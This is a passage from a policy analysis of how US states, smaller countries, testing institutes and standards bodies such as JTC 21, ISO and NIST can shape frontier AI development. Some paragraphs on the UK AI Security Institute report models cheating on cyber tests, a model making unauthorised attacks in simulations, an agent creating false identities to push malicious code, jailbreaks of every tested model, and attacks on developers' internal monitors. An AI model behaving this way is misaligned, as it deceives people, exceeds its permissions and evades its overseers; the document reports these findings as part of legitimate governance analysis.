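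The burden of following several states' rules looks small so far, though the usual objection to state laws is that companies would face fifty sets of them. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline. It could also show other states the outside evaluation it commissioned for Illinois. These laws mostly differ in how much they require, though conflicting requirements would be a real problem.

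A better objection to home-state regulation is that the state may be too close to the companies it regulates. California weakened its bill under industry pressure, and CSIS's account suggests that New York then followed California by weakening its own. The federal government also has classified information about cyberattacks and weapons that no state office can match. These are good reasons to prefer a strong federal law, but weaker reasons to remove state laws before one passes, because Congress might take years to agree on a replacement.

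### An estimate for California and Delaware

| Question | SB 53 | Restructuring conditions | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Safety practice, mainly what developers disclose, including about internal use | Release and safety practice at OpenAI | Safety practice and internal use at OpenAI, and who bears losses |
| Through which channel? | Home jurisdiction | Home jurisdiction, through charity law | Home jurisdiction, through consumer and nuisance law |
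| At what cost to the target? | Low, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Low in revenue, compared with the loss of a restructuring it badly wanted | Low for better containment, but the penalties could be very large |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Possible loss of federal funds, and a federal override | Small, though OpenAI might have left California | Legal costs and political pressure from industry |
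| Compared with what counterfactual? | Leading developers already published frameworks | The nonprofit would probably have lost control of the business | OpenAI was already adding safeguards, and federal and European regulators were asking questions |

California's easiest next step would be to require developers to report any escape from a test environment, whether or not it hurt anyone. OpenAI has already asked for a stronger law, and the same duty would apply to its competitors. An audit requirement would meet more resistance. Wiener has predicted that one could return under Newsom's successor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. The new governor takes office in January 2027.

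## States without a chokepoint or a large market

Most countries make nothing that AI developers can't buy elsewhere, buy too little AI for a ban to worry developers, and have no authority over a developer's head office. The ministry from the first section probably belongs to one of these countries. Such a country can still pass laws, build expertise or work with other governments.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

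*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and colleagues, is the most detailed survey of such laws. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and Peru. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a rule as absent only when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

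Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these, Brazil had 18, and the other eighteen jurisdictions had 41 between them, though ten of those had none. Britain's 12 come from two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none of them puts a duty on the maker of a general-purpose model.

The gap between what provisions say and what is legally enforceable is widest in testing. The researchers counted 136 provisions on tests and audits, but only six were in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. According to the mapping's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU requires a model developer to evaluate its models, but the detailed results also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding duty that reaches developers. The discrepancy matters little in practice because the maximum fine under the Korean law is 30 million won, or roughly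 $20,000. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with stricter duties, but none had passed when the survey ended.

Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the EU's own Act, which helps the EU score well, and they left out defence and national security. They also coded what the texts require rather than what companies do. Their interviews suggest that non-binding texts can still change what companies do. Guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates isn't law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to one Chilean expert, chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. In both cases the government changed how businesses use AI but changed nothing at the companies that trained the models.

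### What a small market can ask for

The earlier example of a developer that earns $40 billion a year shows why governments get some concessions more easily than others. The regulator there controlled 15% of the developer's revenue. If a small country controls 0.5%, a one-year ban costs the developer $200 million in revenue but saves it $100 million in running costs, so its loss from refusing, L, is $100 million.

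| Demand | Lowest q at which the developer complies, 15% market | Lowest q, 0.5% market |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests costing $50 million | just under 2% | 50% |
| Three-month delay in that market only | about 18% | about 18% |
| Three-month delay worldwide | none | none |

A small country can ask a developer for a later local release date, or perhaps a label on chatbots, about as credibly as the EU can, because the cost of complying and the loss from refusing both shrink with the size of the market. The exception is a local feature with a high fixed cost, which a small market may not justify. Extra tests cost the same whoever asks for them, so the developer has to think a ban far more likely before it agrees to a small country's request than to the EU's.

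A small country can reduce the work its requests create for a developer by asking for something that a larger market already requires. Sending it a copy of a report written for the EU, for example, takes almost no extra work. A small country could also draw on the powers of the EU's AI Office. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a government could keep its own database of serious incidents, sorted by the categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the AI Office. The developer would then face questions from a regulator it can't easily ignore.

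### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has achieved more through expertise than any other country without a large market to use as leverage over developers. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI their recent core models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also gave AISI non-public tools and details of safeguards for some of its work. A tester who knows how a filter works can look for its weak points directly instead of guessing, as an ordinary customer must.

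By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and testers could still "jailbreak" all of them (get them to ignore their safeguards). Jailbreaking took 40 times as long as it had two years earlier, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and at solving problems in the laboratory.

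AISI has also studied how models behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber ability. In September it found that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software that other programs depend on, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI systems, which gives a foreign government some view of internal use.

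The tests also carry risks, and a government that sets up a testing body should expect accidents. Over four days in July, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. eWEEK reports that in the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities online and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It disclosed the incident and then made its test systems more secure.

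Developers have changed their systems because of this work. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that researchers from AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had found previously unknown vulnerabilities and methods of attack in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AISI says the institutes and the companies worked together to find and fix weaknesses. The UK government also says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

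This is better evidence of influence than most small states have, but it comes from organisations that want the partnership to look useful. They also credit the British and American institutes jointly, so outsiders cannot tell how much would have changed without AISI. The known changes are repairs to safeguards. There is no public sign that AISI's findings have led a company to delay a release or stop a training run. A developer has its own reasons to fix a flaw in a filter, and AISI saves it the work of finding the flaw. A delay would cost far more than a repair, and AISI cannot penalise a company that refuses.

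AISI has no legal powers, so the companies choose which models it tests and what to do about the results. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Narayan has not ruled out a law requiring testing before release. Such a law would protect AISI if a company changed its mind about testing. It could also make developers more guarded, and they might hand over the model but withhold the safeguard details that make AISI's tests so useful.

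A British law would also do little if the American government forbade developers to share their models. According to *СМИ* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models. Four days later AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had already released that model to the public. In October the administration had still not published its rules for new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed sharing with foreign governments among what remained unclear. Even a short interruption in access would matter, because there are only a few weeks in which to test a model before its release.

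### Washington decides who gets the models

The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models shows how much other countries depend on the US government. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of American export controls on an AI model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company believed officials had learned that users could get around the safeguards of one model, Fable 5, by asking it to read some code and repair the flaws. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws. AISI had helped test those safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everybody else.

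The government lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to DW. It had also trained new filters, which CAISI tested. Anthropic said the filters would block the technique 99.9% of the time but would also flag more harmless coding requests, CyberScoop reports. AISI can ask a developer for a change like this, but the US government got it by taking the product off the market.

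Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The more powerful Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organisations, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to partners abroad. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the administration doesn't give approval for private companies' releases.

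Graylin and Rosenwasser say some countries and companies responded to the order by promoting models that Washington can't switch off. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download one day after the order. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen the next day, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of the risk of export controls. Z.ai must have started building its model before the order, so the order probably changed the company's marketing more than its plans.

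These alternatives limit what a country would lose if Washington cut it off. AISI found that recent open models, including GLM-5.2, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A country with enough chips to run them would therefore fall behind by roughly that long on cyber tasks. It would also depend less on the United States and more on Chinese developers, who could stop publishing their models.

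### A treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, have proposed that non-frontier states work together on a treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The researchers don't assume that the United States or China will cooperate at first. They argue that a country that stays out of the race would otherwise have to ally itself with one of the two and hope that its ally keeps control of the AI and still respects its sovereignty after winning.

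The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then a country could sign without having to confront a superpower almost alone. Once the treaty was in force, members would do the following:

- They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
- If a country did dangerous AI research outside an agreed system of inspection, they would impose penalties that rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
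- In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent threat equal to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

The members would agree in advance on the penalty for each breach and impose it together. A target would know what to expect, and its retaliation would fall on all the members rather than on one. As more countries joined, a country would lose more by staying out. The researchers hope that the United States or China would eventually join, because either could badly weaken the other by joining.

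### Free riders and escalation

The treaty's entry threshold is based on shares of world GDP and population, which are poor measures of control over the supply of compute. The EU and India together have roughly a fifth of the world's GDP and somewhat more than a fifth of its people, so the treaty could begin with them alone. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips but has less than 1% of each. A coalition could meet the threshold without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan and have much less control over compute than its size suggests.

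Each country would also have a reason to stay out and let the others join. Suppose a country values the treaty's success at $100 billion, joining costs it $5 billion in lost trade and American goodwill, and each new member raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The country would spend $5 billion for an expected gain of $1 billion, so it stays out. If thirty similar countries joined, each would have an expected gain of $30 billion for its $5 billion. But any one of them would do better by leaving, since it would save $5 billion and lose only $1 billion in expected gain.

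The treaty's trade restrictions are meant to solve this problem. In the example, they would work if they cost an outsider more than $4 billion. If the United States then offered the outsider better access to American models, and that access were worth $3 billion, the restrictions would have to cost more than $7 billion. A coalition with 20% of the world economy might manage this against a small neighbour that trades mostly with its members, but it would struggle against a country whose main export market is the United States.

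It would have even more trouble with the superpowers. If members supplied a fifth of a target's foreign inputs and the elasticity of substitution, s, were 3, cutting the target off would make its foreign inputs about 12% more expensive overall. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would pay that. The proposal acknowledges that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks it is close to winning, so it calls for countries to sign early.

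Penalties fixed in advance make a threat more believable because no member has to find the courage to impose them later, but they also make it harder to back down. If American researchers crossed a red line by accident, or were only suspected of crossing one, the treaty would push every member towards a trade war. Members would often be unsure whether a line had been crossed, because the most important research happens inside companies that let few outsiders in. The self-defence clause is the hardest to believe, since both likely targets have nuclear weapons. If those targets assumed that the coalition would never use the clause, it would give the coalition little extra leverage while still adding danger.

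The proposal may be more useful as a plan for an emergency. Schwab and colleagues summarise work by Chatham House researchers, who think serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Governments would then have little time to write a treaty, and a draft with agreed definitions and inspection rules could save them months.

### Leicht's case for working at home

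The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the whole attempt to steer frontier development from abroad is a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he praises the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers for being honest about how much pressure steering would take. But he thinks their plan rewards any member that defects and leaves the members no way to back out.

Leicht argues more broadly that a country can regulate foreign companies most easily when few politicians are watching, because officials can settle the details quietly and companies get used to complying before anyone objects. The GDPR benefited from this. AI is now one of the most closely watched subjects in politics, and the US government looks out for foreign rules that bind American companies. Leicht expects that a developer would ask the US government for help as soon as a European rule became seriously burdensome,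 and that a Democratic president wouldn't welcome such rules either.

Leicht also thinks that trying to influence frontier AI development does harm. In the United States, opponents can dismiss a safety rule as a European import. In other countries, people who work on AI safety seem to be asking their governments to use scarce influence on a global cause rather than on the national interest, so ministers stop listening to them on other subjects. He would rather have them help governments defend against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, develop protective technology, and prepare for income to move from local workers to American companies that the country can't tax. He thinks misuse may hit these countries early, because their governments have given AI less attention and their people have enough money to attract criminals.

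The June order and the reported ban on sharing models with Britain have since supported part of this argument, because they suggest that Washington wants control over who gets American AI, even among its allies. Leicht's doubt that the EU's Code of Practice adds much to California's SB 53 now looks weaker, because EU rules led OpenAI to report more about the incidents of summer 2026 than California's law did. He offers little evidence, beyond his own observation, that safety work has made people less credible at home.

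Schwab and colleagues conclude from their mapping that governments have already made the change Leicht recommends, because most of their rules concern how people use AI. Of the 127 bans they found, 90 concern a use and only 24 concern what a system can do. But laws on use aren't the same as the defences Leicht has in mind, since a country can forbid AI-assisted fraud without giving its banks any better way to stop it.

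Following Leicht's advice would change little at a frontier developer, so it doesn't help a ministry that wants to influence one. But trying to influence developers may not be the best use of the ministry's money. It could improve its hospitals' defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks without Washington's permission, and it could see the result.

### Brokers and pooled chokepoints

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about states between the two superpowers. Nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers, and neither the United States nor China can readily check the other's claims about its AI. Both may therefore come to rely on third-party certificates and audits. Tran argues that South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence by providing them, by delaying their choice between the two sides, and by helping to reconcile different sets of rules.

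The role of auditor would suit a small country with a good reputation, but only if both superpowers wanted one. An auditor needs to see the models, and Britain's experience suggests that even a close ally can't count on getting access. The role would become much more valuable if the United States and China agreed to limits and each wanted to check the other's compliance. A country would have to train its inspectors before then, without knowing whether anyone would hire them.

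In a later essay, Leicht put the price of a frontier developer outside the United States at $500 billion. The blogger guywj, replying in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that allies first try pooling what they already have to bargain for access to American models. Their assets include ASML's machines, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Guywj admits that Washington might pick off the allies one by one, but points out that a $500 billion project would face the same danger and cost far more.

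The items on the list differ greatly in strength. Developers can't replace ASML's machines, but they can find energy and industrial data in many places. A typical country has none of the strong items and could contribute only money, diplomatic support or a small market. It would depend on the Netherlands and South Korea to take most of the risk, and neither has shown any wish to threaten the United States on its own behalf.

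### Trading support for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes that US allies bargain for their own future rather than for slower AI development. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence first and the American economy to leave the rest of the world far behind. But the United States needs help to stay ahead of China, and its allies could ask for something in return.

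In the plan's first stage, allies would seek access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy shares in the developers, and use so much American AI that cutting them off would hurt those developers. They would also back American foreign policy. If the United States still refused, they would need a credible alternative, which Forethought thinks only China could provide. Later, they might demand a way to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

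The second stage is a precaution in case the allies lose their economic weight anyway. They would ask the United States to design its superintelligence to refuse to help attack or dominate them. Forethought acknowledges that this would be difficult. To make the promise binding, the United States would have to be unable to retrain or replace the AI, which means permanently giving the AI political and military control. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that nobody could undo the arrangement.

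The parts of the first stage that use rewards look more practical. A developer short of computing capacity may welcome a new data centre, and a reward doesn't provoke retaliation. But the US government can still order an American company to stop serving foreigners, wherever its computers are, and a contract with the company wouldn't prevent that. Washington may not believe a threat to turn to China, or a Dutch threat to withhold lithography machines, because it may doubt that an ally would accept the consequences. A country could make a milder threat more credible by running Chinese open models in a few public services.

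The plan offers little to a country that wants AI development to be safer. Forethought mentions that stronger allies could press for a pause, but it also warns that alerting governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner. Hosting data centres and buying shares in developers would probably speed up development.

### An estimate for a typical state

| Question | Domestic law | Testing expertise | Coalition treaty |
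|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Uses, and sometimes the local release date | Safety practice, mainly repairs to safeguards | Pace, if states with chokepoints and at least one superpower joined |
| Through which channel? | Market access, and regulators that already supervise banks and shops | Expertise | Market access and control over supply, pooled among members |
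| At what cost to the target? | Low for local changes, too high for changes to the model | Low, because developers want to know about weaknesses | Giving up its most ambitious research |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Small for local rules | Salaries, secure computers and accidents in testing, and access that Washington can end | Lost trade and access to models, and possibly military conflict |
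| Compared with what counterfactual? | Companies may already offer the same features because of EU law | Developers, CAISI and private testers would find some of the same flaws | No treaty exists, so nothing has changed yet |

With one year and a small budget, the ministry would probably do best to lend a few specialists to an institute that already has access to models. A new institute could spend most of that year negotiating for access. AISI is open to partners. It agreed with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work together on evaluation and share findings, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. The specialists could work on one narrow problem, such as how often a company's internal monitors miss an agent that hides what it is doing. If they published their test as free software, as AISI does with many of its tools, developers could keep running it even if the US government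 ended the ministry's access.

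## Standards bodies and the writing of technical rules

A ministry that can't close a large market can still send people to the committees that write technical standards. A technical standard is a written specification that people in an industry agree on so that their products fit together or reach a known level of quality. Some standards set a limit. Under the European standard for bicycle helmets, testers drop a helmet with a dummy head inside, and the head may not decelerate at more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity. Others set out a procedure. ISO 9001, on quality management, requires a factory to record its defects and correct their causes, but the factory decides how many defects it will accept.

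Most standards come from private associations. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) bring together national bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. CEN and CENELEC do the same within Europe. Experts draft the text, usually on their employers' time, and work by consensus, meaning that no important group maintains a serious objection.

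A standards body can't fine anyone, so its documents matter only when somebody else gives them force. A law can presume that a company has complied if it follows the standard. Buyers can refuse suppliers that lack a certificate. Courts can ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a company that ignored a well-known standard will struggle to show that it did. Following common practice isn't a complete defence, though. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug company liable for two barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, although few other tug companies supplied them.

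### What Europe asked its committee to write

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to support the AI Act. The European Files lists the ten subjects: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).

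Since 1985, EU legislators have written broad requirements for products and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act, for instance, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can set out how to choose and measure that level.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how such a standard acquires legal force. Once the standards bodies have finished it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but the University of Birmingham's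 *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* argues that most will find it impractical to ignore the standard.

None of this yet applies to the models that frontier developers train. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity.

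JTC 21 might still influence frontier developers through their customers. A company that builds hiring software on an OpenAI model will need to know how OpenAI tested the model. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that developers of such models would want products built on them to meet some EU requirements by default. That effect can't be large before the high-risk duties begin.

### Why the standards were late

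The committee missed its first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, came into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months before the Commission's original request and GPT-6 Astra a month before EN 18286 came into force.

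Part of the delay came from a dispute over an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An unnamed committee member told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt the standard for quality management (*Bias baked in*, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. A bank using the ISO definition could weigh the harm from unfairly refusing loans against the profit from a cheaper system. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed the work by over a year.

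Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found other problems with how detailed the requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together. The committee also had to write tests for discrimination, which was new for harmonised standards. Earlier ones had dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to develop standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts. The standards bodies would also skip the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation, and save the comments for the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

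### How the delay changed the law

On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act. It came into force six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* sets out the new dates. The duties for systems used in areas such as employment and education moved by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved by a year, to 2 August 2028.

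The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites late standards and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The committee thus helped to delay a law that it had no power to amend, partly because companies had no substitute for its work. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use that power. If those specifications had been ready, the committee's delay would have mattered much less.

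Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were slowing the work on purpose. The companies had a financial motive. For example, a company that expected high-risk duties to cost it 30 million euros a year would save 40 million from a 16-month delay, far more than it would pay a few employees to attend meetings. But this doesn't prove that companies caused the delay, and the technical difficulties could explain much of it. Worries about Europe's competitiveness might have led politicians to postpone the duties even if the standards had been ready.

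*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary that considers the Act too demanding, argues that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems without fixing the law's real problems. For some products, the reprieve may last beyond the new start date. A company that starts selling a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling it without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore escape rules that would have covered it under the original timetable.

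The Commission had proposed to make the timing depend even more on the standards. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The proposal also set latest possible dates. A committee that finished early would have brought the duties forward, so members who wanted them late would have had a reason to work slowly. Parliament and the member states instead adopted the latest dates as fixed dates, so another committee delay will postpone the duties only if legislators change the law again.

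### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to take part.

| Group | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The European Commission cites a survey with a different result. JTC 21's own inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and more than half of the respondents were civil society representatives, public authorities, academics or independent experts. The two counts may classify consultants differently, since a self-employed consultant could answer as an independent expert. Each count could also have missed people. Consultants have good reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn,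 but other members may not, and busy company engineers may ignore questionnaires.

Industry's share of the committee can't be determined from either count. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the committee's membership as more than 300. If there were exactly 300 members, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would make up 26% of them, but industry's share could be as high as 78% if everyone the campaigners missed also worked in industry.

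Headcounts are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations, which do the voting. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of these delegations. Another expert remembered people from seven countries making much the same point, and they all turned out to have the same manager.

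Groups representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote, but they do have some influence. A small-business association, for example, runs the working group responsible for quality management and risk management. Large companies' influence also seems to have limits, since they pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that served their interests, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable. Their numbers may have helped them delay the work more than decide its outcome.

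In November 2026, after examining a complaint about the process, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) nevertheless urges the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. Outsiders could at least check claims about industry's influence if members had to name their employers and consultants had to name their clients.

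### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, choose safeguards and check whether they work. The standard lists 38 possible safeguards, and the organisation must explain any it leaves out. For certification, the organisation chooses which part of its business to cover, and an outside auditor then checks that it follows its own system.

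The standard doesn't set limits on any model. A developer that follows the required process can decide that a risk is acceptable, record the decision and keep its certificate. Certification might still reveal that a company is ignoring its written safety policy.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified, more than a year after it published its own safety policy. It presented the certificate as outside confirmation of its approach and didn't announce any new limit on its models. An audit can lead a company to keep better records or assign clearer responsibilities, but the public evidence is consistent with Anthropic having certified what it already did. The certificate is also commercially useful because a bank buying access to a model can ask for it instead of sending a long questionnaire.

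EN 18286 is also mainly about procedure, but it is meant to serve the AI Act's aim of protecting people. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product itself. But Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, warned that a company could complete every required step to reduce bias and still sell a biased system. The standard is too new to have changed much, and no frontier developer has to follow it for a general-purpose model.

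### NIST and its AI centre

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has no power to regulate AI companies. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, advises organisations to assign responsibility for AI risks and to identify, measure and manage them. The framework is voluntary. It sets out a procedure and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

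State laws have given this kind of guidance some force. Texas offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Today a developer could give that explanation in general terms. If NIST published a precise method for testing whether an agent can escape from a test environment, a vague explanation would be harder to defend, even without a new state law.

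NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) writes guidance and also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after its tests, described in the previous section, are better evidence of changed practice than a certificate is.

CAISI had the most influence when another part of the government made the threat, as when CAISI tested Anthropic's new filters before the US government lifted the export controls of June 2026. That test came closer to limiting a model than anything in ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it arose from a dispute over a single technique and doesn't bind other developers.

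### Whether standards can spread quietly

Standards may spread where laws would meet resistance, because companies help write them and few politicians follow the details. International trade rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from ISO or IEC, according to figures cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. Siegmann and Anderljung thought ISO and NIST standards might spread around the world as EU rules had.

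ISO is also attractive to a small country because each participating country has one vote, whatever the size of its market. If only a handful of people do most of the drafting, one or two capable specialists could also have more influence there than in a negotiation between governments.

When the US Commerce Secretary renamed CAISI, he told it to guard against burdensome foreign rules and help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The US government would therefore probably oppose a strict limit on frontier models in a standards committee as well. Companies that accept a procedure because it costs them little would also have more reason to resist a limit.

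Slow consensus is a more serious problem for some standards than for others. A rule about who must approve a risky experiment can last for years, but a test for dangerous abilities may be out of date within months, because models learn to pass it or people find new ways around safeguards. A committee could standardise how to report a test, including how much effort the testers made and which safeguards were switched off, and leave the test questions to institutes that can change them quickly.

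Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that traditional standard-setting can adapt fast enough and proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Certification would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which most product standards leave out.

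The more a developer expects to lose in lawsuits, the more reason it has to accept the offer. If certification cost $50 million a year, a developer that expected to pay $200 million a year over customers' misuse would join, but one that expected to pay only $10 million would stay out. Because developers would choose their certifier, competition could also push certifiers to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on a government able to recognise a lax certifier and willing to remove its authorisation.

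The ministry's best opportunity is probably to help fill the gap in Europe's standards for general-purpose models. It could help draft a common method for reporting model escapes from test environments before the Commission asks for one, and propose the same text at ISO. Developers already have to report some incidents, so a shared format would add little work, and regulators in Brussels and California could refer to it.

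| Question | JTC 21 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST and CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Uses, through the design of high-risk systems and the date their duties begin | Safety practice, mostly records and responsibilities | Safety practice, through test methods and repairs to safeguards |
| Through which channel? | Standards, backed by access to the EU market | Standards, backed by customers who want a certificate | Standards and expertise, sometimes backed by state law or export controls |
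| At what cost to the target? | Moderate for makers of high-risk systems, very little so far for frontier developers | Low, mainly staff time and audit fees | Low for voluntary tests, high when a model's return to the market depends on them |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Staff time, and possible opposition from industry and Washington | Staff time, and the risk that members block a stricter text | Loss of developers' cooperation, or new instructions from the administration |
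| Compared with what counterfactual? | Late national authorities and worries about competitiveness might have postponed the duties anyway | Anthropic had a safety policy before it had a certificate | Developers, AISI and private testers would find some of the same flaws |

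## Insurers and the pricing of AI risk

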